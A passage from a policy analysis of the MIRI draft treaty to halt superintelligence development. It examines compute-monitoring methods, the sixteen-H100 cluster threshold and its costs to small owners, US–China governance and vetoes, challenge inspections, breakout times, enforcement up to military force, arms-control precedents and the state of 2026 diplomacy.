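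That calculation depends on the layers being independent. Network taps and power sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so someone who compromised the cluster could defeat both. A government could also attack every layer at once by using loyal staff, falsifying records and tampering with sensors. But each additional deception needs more people, and the human methods help most when many people are involved. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with Gemini. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that AI may reduce the number of people needed.

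Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start almost immediately, which makes them especially important in the early years, while engineers are still developing the technical layers. Nobody knows how effective they would be against a small, carefully chosen team.

Baker and colleagues designed their system for rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. They say that sensors outside the chips are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation. Under the MIRI draft, very little would be tolerable in a large data centre, because 0.1 percent of 100,000 chips is enough for a banned run. This difficulty comes from the draft's low training limit, so raising the hardware threshold from sixteen chips to a thousand would not reduce it.

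### Trade secrets and espionage

Equipment that detects violations could also be used to steal secrets. Researchers have used the magnetic field around a GPU to work out the design of the model running on it, and reconstructed users' text from signals that some models give off. A probe fast enough to recognise a disguised training run might reveal similar information. A meter for the whole building that takes a few readings a second should reveal much less, but it would also miss small violations.

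Hashes have a similar weakness. If a hash covered a single word of a model's answer, inspectors could recover the word by hashing every word in the vocabulary and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could identify sequences of up to about seven tokens (words or parts of words) within a month. Covering at least ten tokens with each hash would prevent this.

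To keep monitoring devices from spying or sabotaging the chips, Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published designs. Each side could take apart a random sample of the devices, and none would connect to the internet. The owner's staff would accompany inspectors, as they long have in nuclear arms control. A trusted cluster could limit its report to "pass" or "fail", so the report could carry very little stolen information.

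These safeguards address much of the objection from companies, which already let cloud providers and contractors near their systems. Governments would find it harder to accept inspections of military work. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but the automated methods are the least mature, and they depend on physical access to prevent tampering. A state that wanted to cheat would have a strong incentive to do so in a military data centre and to describe the whole building as sensitive.

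### Switching the chips off

If the agency can't get enough assurance about a data centre, the MIRI draft would have the owner switch off the AI chips while inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off.

Keeping chips powered off is by far the easiest condition to verify. A chip without power can't compute, so inspectors need only a disconnected cable, a seal and a camera, and the owner doesn't have to reveal any code, data or customers. This would work with 2026 technology and at any training limit.

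The rule also puts the burden of proof on chip owners. Those who could not or would not demonstrate compliance would lose the use of their chips, even if inspectors had no evidence of a violation. That gives companies a reason to accept intrusive checks and help pay for better ones. But if the agreement began before secure methods were ready, the agency might have to shut down a large share of the world's AI chips or accept weaker assurance than the draft requires. Governments would probably resist a shutdown most strongly at military sites, where the other checks are weakest.

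## What would a low threshold cost, and who would pay?

The companies that own most of the world's AI chips would face monitoring under almost any version of this regime. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Lowering the hardware threshold from a thousand H100s to sixteen would make little difference to them. It would extend monitoring to universities, hospitals and small companies, which hold a small share of the chips but probably make up most of the owners.

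### Who owns more than sixteen H100s?

There seems to be no public count of the clusters above the MIRI draft's limit. Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters leaves out any built after 2024 with less computing power than 1,000 H100s. Even for larger systems, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *GPU Clusters* that the list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Epoch AI has also broken down the ownership of NVIDIA's chips, except for about a quarter of their computing power. Neoclouds may hold most of that quarter, and the rest includes universities, hospitals and most start-ups. Governments have little reason to publish what their armed forces own.

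Surveys give clearer data on academic institutions. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found 87 computing clusters at German universities and colleges, 15 of them built around GPUs. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) lists about 2,200 GPUs across nine research institutions. If each institution keeps its chips in one place, at least eight of the nine have a covered cluster. The possible exception is the University of Western Australia, which has 38 older chips.

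None of the nine would reach Aguirre's limit of 1,000 H100s. The largest, the national science agency CSIRO, has 444. A limit of 16, however, would bring institutions like these under the regime.

Many users of such clusters are not trying to build more powerful AI. Swinburne University's GPUs serve astronomers as well as AI researchers. *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (Sharif, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared cluster at the University of Memphis that supports work on farming, transport and health, partly for nearby institutions with few resources of their own.

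The better-known start-ups would gain less from a higher limit, because they are already too big to fall under it. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists a cluster of 13,800 chips belonging to the French developer Mistral and one of 1,024 at E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company.

A low threshold could burden many owners who hold a small share of the chips. As a rough calculation, suppose that 2 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips are in clusters larger than sixteen H100s but smaller than a thousand, and that these clusters average 100 chips, which makes about 4,000 clusters. Raising the limit to a thousand would free 4,000 owners from monitoring and still cover 98 percent of the chips. But each of the unmonitored clusters could then complete, in about four months, a training run that the MIRI draft bans.

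### What would small owners lose?

Under the MIRI draft, owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, since many organisations already rent computing power from the cloud. They are probably right in the case of a researcher who submits a job and waits for the result.

The loss would be greater for owners with a reason to keep their chips on site. A hospital may have bought its own chips so that patient records never leave the building. An engineering laboratory may need to rewire its machines, and a university may want students to learn how to run a cluster as well as use one.

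The siting rules would also cause problems. Under the draft, states should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the chips are doing. But universities often run GPUs and ordinary processors in one system, and Scher and colleagues concede that separating them might be more trouble than monitoring them together. The agency could also order a state to consolidate its chips into fewer buildings, and the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

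Governments could bear much of the financial cost. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could rely on the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. At H100 prices, buying every chip in the 4,000 hypothetical clusters would cost about $13 billion, less than 5 percent of what Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent on buildings and equipment in 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. But compensation would not cover interrupted research. Inspecting a cluster of twenty chips may also take nearly as much staff time as inspecting one with two hundred.

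### Newer chips shrink the limit

A limit of sixteen H100s would allow fewer than sixteen chips of a faster model. Parshall calculates that one of NVIDIA's eight-chip B200 servers has the speed of about 18 H100s, so buying one would put its owner over the limit. A laboratory that replaced an eight-chip server of A100s, the generation before the H100, with a B200 server would go from about 2.5 H100-equivalents to about 18 without owning any more chips.

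The draft's separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is often stricter still. The table shows how many chips of each kind someone could keep unmonitored in one place, based on the memory sizes listed in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Most chips allowed | Their combined speed in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 16 | 5 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
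| H200 | 141 GB | 9 | 9 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 6 | 14 |

The H100 is the only chip here that reaches both limits together. The others reach the memory limit first, which severely affects old equipment. Seventeen A100s would need monitoring although they are only about as fast as five H100s. The University of Sydney's 108 V100s, a model NVIDIA introduced in 2017, are together about as fast as 14 H100s but exceed the memory limit.

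The memory limit is meant to hinder training spread over many small sites. Slow chips are of limited use for such training even if they have plenty of memory, so negotiators could spare many old clusters by applying the limit only above some minimum speed. They could do less for buyers of new equipment, because the extra speed that makes a B200 server attractive to a university also makes it more useful for prohibited training.

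### Would gaming computers count?

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, predicts that controls on AI chips would have "minimal impact on consumer hardware". It says an H100 typically performs AI work tens to thousands of times faster than a standard computer.

That comparison is with the central processor of an ordinary computer. Readers objected that a gaming card is a fairer comparison, since gamers would be the first consumers to reach the limit. A contributor to the supplement agreed that this might make more sense, and thought the gap between an H100 and the best gaming cards was probably less than tenfold. The contributor still defended the original comparison as a guide to how much the treaty would burden the public. The contributor expected the treaty to control the desktop GPUs that NVIDIA sells for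 AI work, which are often within threefold of its data-centre chips.

If the gap were tenfold, it would take more than 160 gaming cards to exceed the MIRI draft's speed limit. But 41 of NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming cards, which have 32 gigabytes of memory each, would exceed the memory limit whatever their speed.

Few people own 41 gaming cards, but businesses do. Under the draft, chips in the same place count together even if nothing connects them, so a large gaming café or an animation studio could have a covered cluster.

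Whether the café would be covered depends on the draft's unfinished definition of an AI chip. Hardware made for other purposes may count if people can effectively repurpose it, but the draft leaves the precise test to an unwritten annex. Scher and colleagues say there is no clear dividing line, and that they rely on total computing capacity instead. Elsewhere they suggest that inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards lack. The capacity test would probably cover the café, while the memory test would probably exempt it.

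Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue for exempting gaming cards. They acknowledge that the best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips and are arguably better value. But they think that legal and practical obstacles would keep anyone from using gaming cards on a large scale, and that a single buyer who acquired a large share would attract attention. Governments could not recall the cards already sold, so restricting new ones would do little to stop malicious users. They conclude that the benefits would probably not justify the paperwork and the harm to trade.

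Their reasoning fits a regime aimed at very large clusters better than it fits the MIRI draft. If gaming cards were exempt, someone could keep hundreds of them without monitoring. Even if each card had only a tenth of an H100's speed, 320 of them would have twice the computing speed the draft allows. They could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year, although it would take longer in practice because gaming cards exchange data slowly. An exemption would therefore weaken the limit considerably, but counting every card would extend it to people who have nothing to do with AI.

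The problem will grow as gaming cards improve. Under the draft, states should make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Once a single gaming card was faster than an H100, officials would have to monitor individual consumer purchases or raise that limit.

### Costs beyond the owners

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the wider drawbacks of their agreement. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could leak sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would also suffer losses, which the paper does not estimate.

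A low threshold could cause very large losses for AI companies and chipmakers. Microsoft, Google and Meta spent about $270 billion on capital projects in 2025. They do not say how much of this was for AI, but the growth in spending came mainly from it. Many of the data centres could still run existing models, but a company that expected to train much larger ones would have paid for capacity it could no longer use as planned. NVIDIA would also lose sales if the agreement capped chip production.

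Countries outside the two leading powers would lose some control over their own AI development. Epoch AI reports that projects to strengthen a country's own AI capacity, known as "sovereign AI", made up 15 percent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in 2025. Customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom accounted for most of it. These countries are buying chips partly to depend less on foreign companies. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors could each block a medium-sized training run on those chips.

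Most of these burdens come from the limits on training and would remain even if the hardware threshold were much higher. An AI company barred from training a new model above 10^24 FLOP loses about as much whether inspectors visit clusters of sixteen chips or only those of a thousand. The risk of leaks grows with the number of places inspected, but the most valuable secrets are in the large data centres that any regime would cover. The low threshold mainly adds demands on small owners and the work of finding them, and the objections about civil liberties are strongest for these additions.

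### Surveillance and the concentration of power

Some of the clearest warnings come from researchers who want to monitor AI compute. Shavit rejected the surveillance that policing personal computers would require, and Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could hinder innovation and centralise information and power. They limited their proposals to very large projects, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users.

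The privacy objection becomes stronger as the threshold falls, because the search comes to rely on electricity records, undercover officers and informants, and most of the people investigated would be innocent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, brought the lawsuit over the Sacramento utility's customer lists. A search for AI clusters would mainly target businesses, which Parshall notes have weaker protection against searches than households under American law. That makes the search easier to carry out, but it could still harm a small company or a university.

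Critics of state power can also object that governments might misuse the system. The MIRI draft allows for features that would let its governing council, initially the United States and China, disable chips remotely if inspectors could not verify their use. A government with a register of every sizeable cluster and the means to switch each one off could use both against political opponents, newspapers or commercial rivals. The possibility alone could make owners cautious. Baker and colleagues recommend particular care with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Requiring approval from two governments that usually disagree would provide some protection, but less for anyone both wanted to silence.

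Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally to safety policies that depend on a single chokepoint. In the MIRI draft that chokepoint is compute. The draft is meant to restrain the leading AI companies, but it could also entrench them because they already control much of the compute. Small owners would move their chips into larger data centres, many of which belong to the biggest cloud companies. Established developers could go on selling models trained with up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while a new competitor could train with no more than 10^24, one five-hundredth as much. Large companies can also afford staff to deal with inspectors.

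Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse their agreement, but argue that having no agreement is far more likely to end in authoritarian rule. If someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They could gain economic and military power that nobody else could challenge, with little public oversight and perhaps no way to remove them. Preventing superintelligence would give societies time to decide who should control it. Scher and colleagues add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They argue that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

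The book's supplement also argues that if governments wait until small numbers of chips are dangerous, the remaining ways of stopping superintelligence will take away more personal freedom.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would rather have no agreement, provided that superintelligence is realistic in the near future. Someone who doubts that would see a definite increase in state power in exchange for protection against a danger they consider remote. The comparison with an uncontrolled race also doesn't show why the limit should be sixteen chips. A regime that monitored only clusters of more than a thousand chips would need far less surveillance, and if it also prevented superintelligence, it would do as much to stop a handful of people from taking power. Pointing to existing surveillance is a weak defence too, since many people who would object to monitoring small clusters also object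 to the surveillance that already exists.

### Less burdensome designs

The simplest way to reduce the burden is to monitor only large clusters. A threshold of 1,000 H100s would exempt all nine of the Australian institutions, and a threshold of 10,000 would exempt nearly everyone except large companies and governments. But an unmonitored cluster just below either threshold could complete the MIRI draft's banned training run within two weeks, so a high hardware threshold makes sense only with a much higher limit on training.

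A higher threshold would be easier to evade by dividing the work. Scher and Thiergart consider a secret project spread over several clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide such a cluster. They would rather track the chips than search for data centres.

Governments could instead regulate companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre propose licensing developers, and *A Narrow Path* also proposes requiring cloud providers to check who their customers are, as do Al Ramiah and colleagues. This would put the duties on the people who decide what to train, and an astronomer with fifty GPUs would not need a licence. Rules for chip owners often miss developers, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, according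 to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Licensing works best on companies that operate openly and have something to lose. A secret laboratory would not apply for a licence, and a military project might not need one. Rival governments also could not independently confirm that each was enforcing its licences unless they inspected some chips as well. Company rules could provide much of the oversight needed inside a country, but they could not replace monitoring between the United States and China.

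A third approach would **set limits on what models can do**. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a new frontier model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any unacceptable risk before releasing it widely. Such a rule would cover small but dangerous models without limiting the size of harmless ones.

The main drawback of testing models is that a test can reveal a dangerous model only after someone has built it, which is why MIRI chose to limit computation instead. Inspectors would also need to know that the developer had submitted every model it trained. For frontier models, that would again require monitoring large clusters, but not inspecting a university department with twenty chips.

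The agency could also register small clusters without inspecting them. Sellers would record every transfer of AI chips, and owners of more than sixteen H100s would report where the chips were, but only owners of clusters above a thousand would have to accept inspectors or move their chips. A university with a small cluster could keep it in its own building. Investigators could still notice a buyer collecting hundreds of chips at scattered addresses, and the agency would know where small clusters were if better algorithms later made them dangerous.

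Registration would still give governments a list of who owns computing power, so some critics of surveillance would still object. Registered clusters would also not be routinely checked, so someone with 900 declared H100s could finish a banned training run in about two weeks, before inspectors had a reason to visit.

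## Who would run the regime, and what would happen to violators?

Under the MIRI draft agreement, the United States and China would run the regime together, and other countries could not outvote either of them. Both would sit on an Executive Council that sets policy, pays the regular budget and appoints a Director-General. The Director-General would head the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates inspections and reviews training runs.

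### Two countries, two vetoes

Everything the council initiates needs the consent of both its members, and either can veto an agency decision. Other member states may join the council's debates if it invites them. They may also suggest amendments, but the council can ignore these and amend the treaty without their consent, so a country such as Brazil could have to obey rules it never voted on.

Scher and colleagues chose this structure because no AI agreement could work without both powers and because a small council can change the rules quickly. More countries could join the council later, but each new member would have a veto.

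The vetoes stop either government from loosening the limits on its own, but they also make it harder to tighten them. Suppose researchers discovered a training method that needed a tenth of the computation. The Director-General's emergency power to change training limits for thirty days also covers cluster size, so the Director-General could cut the hardware threshold from sixteen H100s to two. After thirty days, either country could restore the old limit by withholding its approval. When the agreement begins, governments get 120 days to find and move covered clusters, so an emergency cut might expire before many owners had complied.

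### Inspecting a suspected site

Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a site where it suspected illegal work. Once the council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would make it hard to drive away with three servers, but a day is long enough to erase the records of what the servers had computed.

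Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

The MIRI draft also allows only twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changes the number. Parshall's search for steady electricity use left about 7,000 American buildings to visit, which would take 350 years at that rate. Twenty inspections might be enough to investigate large secret projects, but for clusters of twenty or thirty chips, each government would mostly have to trust the other's police.

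The draft relies on national intelligence agencies to fill some of the gap. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the international agency would have to share everything it learned with both. Member states' intelligence has similarly led nuclear inspectors to undeclared work in Iran and North Korea.

The draft would protect whistleblowers more than nuclear safeguards do, since those don't shield informants from their own governments. It would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that prevented a report, and it would also protect whistleblowers' relatives. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the international agreement. But the council would judge the violation, so an American or Chinese whistleblower would depend on a body in which their own government had a veto.

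### Other ways to organise it

Scholefield and colleagues would give the main role to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would oversee audits of developers' models, security and management, and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

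An institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so institutes in other countries would have to accept its results. This is easier for Britain and the United States than for the United States and China. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China still lacks "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

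Two November 2026 articles on the legal site Just Security rely more on self-interest. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. If they are right about the incentives, a regime could depend less on punishment.

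The incentives are disputed, however. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control, that a country expecting a lasting and decisive lead has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival, because it would be giving up part of its advantage.

Governments could also allow only one international body to develop advanced AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* notes that many scholars and policymakers favoured a similar monopoly early in the nuclear era. An AI monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, but states might lose some of their sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a verified agreement between rivals or a non-proliferation regime is most feasible.

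### From a question to an air strike

The MIRI draft describes a series of responses to a suspected violation:

1. A member state sends its concern to the suspected government, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can ask the agency for more evidence or approve a challenge inspection.
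3. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions.
4. Member states can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, they can take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips and destroying its hardware by military force.

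Governments can skip steps in an emergency. A state that uses force must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate if the action meets these requirements.

Under the voting rules, the council cannot formally find that China has broken the agreement unless China agrees. But any member state with credible evidence may attack a Chinese data centre without asking the council, which reviews the attack only afterwards. If the United States were the attacker, it could veto a finding against itself.

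Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for using force. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer program called Stuxnet to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. In each case, the target was much weaker than the attackers and had no nuclear weapons. The precedents are therefore better evidence of how the regime might treat a small country than of how it could restrain either of the two countries in charge.

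The draft also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify early action. That article preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the threat may make it necessary to act first.

### Breakout time

A government that breaks the agreement needs to finish before others can stop it. The time it needs, called breakout time, is shorter if AI chips still exist, because the government can start with a working data centre instead of first having to build chips.

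The formal process takes at least six days if the suspected government uses all the time it has. Five of those are for its explanation and one is for letting inspectors in, without counting any time for the council to deliberate. On the MIRI team's assumptions about speed, different numbers of chips could do the following:

| H100s in the violator's hands | FLOP performed in six days | Time to match the largest training run of 2025 |
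|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 × 10^21 | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^23 | 16 years |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 months |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 6 days |

If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could perform fifty times the banned amount of training before the process ended. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, so these figures are only a rough guide to the breakout time. But they show that the most urgent danger comes from large data centres that inspectors already know about, which lowering the hardware threshold to sixteen chips does not reduce.

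Scher and colleagues hope to manage this danger by keeping chips in relatively few known buildings, where other countries can watch them and disable them if necessary. If members wanted more protection, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. They could instead use chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries, or put important data centres in third countries.

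These measures could make seized chips useless, but they would also give a rival control over a country's computing. They also require hardware that is more secure than current chips.

A country that wants to leave the agreement must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. An honest government might comply, but one that wanted to race for superintelligence would do better to seize its own data centres without notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

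### What if the accusation is wrong?

A short breakout time leaves little opportunity to check the evidence. Suppose American intelligence concludes that a Chinese military data centre is training a banned model. China says the chips are analysing satellite images and refuses to let foreigners in. The model may be finished within weeks if the Americans wait, but if they attack and are wrong, they will have bombed a nuclear-armed country that was complying with the agreement.

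Such a dispute can end in war, as it did in Iraq. Scher and colleagues cite the inspections and bombing of Iraq in the 1990s as a precedent for enforcement. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, partly because they believed Iraq still had banned weapons programmes. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

The promise not to retaliate offers limited protection, since a government under attack would probably say the evidence was false and the promise did not apply. States outside the agreement would not have made the promise. Many data centres are near cities, although Scher and colleagues expect that attackers could usually shut them down without much other damage.

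The draft's low limits would make false or trivial accusations more common. Its definitions presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Read literally, that could include an unapproved run of just over 10^22 FLOP, which might cost about $10,000. The requirement that force be proportionate should rule out bombing a university over such a run, but the presumption would still give a hostile government a legal argument. It would be safer to reserve the presumption for very large runs and leave small offences to the courts of the country where they happen.

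Powerful states can attack data centres whether or not the treaty authorises force, so leaving force out would not remove the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make it harder to use superintelligence as a pretext for an attack. That is plausible, though the rules would restrain the United States and China more if neither could veto a judgment on its own conduct.

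Deterrence would matter less if leaders believed that superintelligence would kill whoever built it. In a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says that nuclear weapons give their owner a strategic advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would destroy its maker along with everyone else. A government that accepted this would have little reason to cheat, but one that thought it could control the system would expect an enormous gain from building it.

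### How well do the precedents fit?

Scher and colleagues say that precedents show a measure is possible, not that it will work. The record of the main agreements they cite is mixed:

| Agreement | What it achieved | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191 members, with inspections of more than 700 facilities | India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, North Korea left, and all four acquired nuclear weapons |
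| Chemical Weapons Convention | Members declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them | Members have been reluctant to use challenge inspections |
| START I (1991) | The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to retire more than 4,000 warheads each | Covered weapons that only governments owned |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned most intermediate-range missiles, with thirteen years of inspections at former production sites | The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations |
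| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Left out underground tests |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is often considered a success because far more countries could have built nuclear weapons than did. It would be a failure by the standard of the MIRI draft, since Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

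START is encouraging because two bitter rivals accepted hundreds of inspections within a few years. But its inspectors counted missiles, which had no civilian use, whereas the same chip can be used to train a dangerous model and serve ordinary customers on the same day. Chips also usually belong to companies, and better algorithms can make them more dangerous without any visible change. A trained model is also much easier to copy than a warhead, since it can spread like any other file.

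*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If AI turns out to be such a technology, the United States and China would have to restrict it without a clear precedent.

The 1963 test ban is the closest precedent for the argument over thresholds. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. The negotiators could not agree on a complete ban, so they settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima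 bomb.

Nuclear test-ban negotiators began with the tests they could check and later put a high limit on much of the rest. They could leave out underground tests at first because such a test did not threaten to end the world. The equivalent for AI would be to control the largest clusters first, but the MIRI draft includes small clusters from the start because its designers think that even a fairly small violation could eventually be fatal.

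### Daley's three warnings

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses this history to examine a more modest agreement. The United States and China would each declare any training run above some limit and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. Even this agreement would face three connected problems.

**The evidence that a country is obeying the rules can also reveal its weaknesses.** Daley draws on research comparing missile silos, which satellites can count, with biotechnology, where the same tank might make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI clusters fall between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but a rival checking them could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

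AI can help inspectors find a hidden training run, but it can also help spies work out a laboratory's plans by combining harmless-looking reports with satellite images and job advertisements. Before handing over data, a government has to consider what a rival might learn from it using future AI systems.

**Measurements cannot settle how much certainty is enough.** Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban warned that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but difficult, and some opponents treated the mere possibility as proof that no ban could work. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about any imaginable way of hiding chips.

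The problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

A sixteen-chip threshold would probably intensify this cycle, because nobody can rule out hidden clusters that small. Opponents in either country would always have a legitimate reason to call the agreement unverifiable.

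Daley recommends designing equipment that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying, and letting the inspected country audit what happens to its data. Experts from both sides should start testing such equipment before negotiations harden their positions. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent for this. It spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, and negotiators later built those methods into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI negotiators would have to work much faster.

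Daley also wants penalties to increase gradually, beginning with closer inspection or the loss of access to the other country's market. These penalties would be easier to reverse after a mistake than an air strike. They would work only if monitors caught a violation during training, since by the end of training the violator could have copied the model.

### Taiwan and countries outside the agreement

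Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues propose following the example of nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

AI chips would be a harder case. The draft's agency would have to share everything it learned with Beijing, so Taiwan would be exposing its most valuable industry to a government that wants to absorb Taiwan. If Taiwan refused, the draft's presumption against selling chipmaking equipment to outsiders could cut TSMC off from its suppliers.

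Other countries would also have strong reasons to join. Members could keep their AI chips, under supervision, while outsiders could not buy chips or the machines that make them. The council could also ban outsiders from renting chips in member countries. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a milder incentive, under which countries that met international AI standards would restrict trade in AI products with those that did not.

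Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. A long halt would therefore have to include countries that never agreed to it. Under the draft, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, which in effect imposes the treaty on everyone else.

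### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed on a limit on AI compute. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, their governments planned a dialogue on AI. At a second summit in September, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

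The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting, BigGo Finance reported.

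Most specialists following the talks expect modest results. In July, an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible yet, and recommended that each country reduce risks for its own sake. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the dialogue to exchanging technical advice and leaving export controls out of it. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce several layers of cooperation rather than a single arms-control treaty.

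Others want the talks to prepare for stronger measures. The Center for American Progress did not expect a treaty either, but urged both governments to discuss slowing frontier development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways to verify such an agreement. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become possible only in a crisis, so political support could arrive suddenly.

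### A path in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their treaty all at once. They sketch one possible path:

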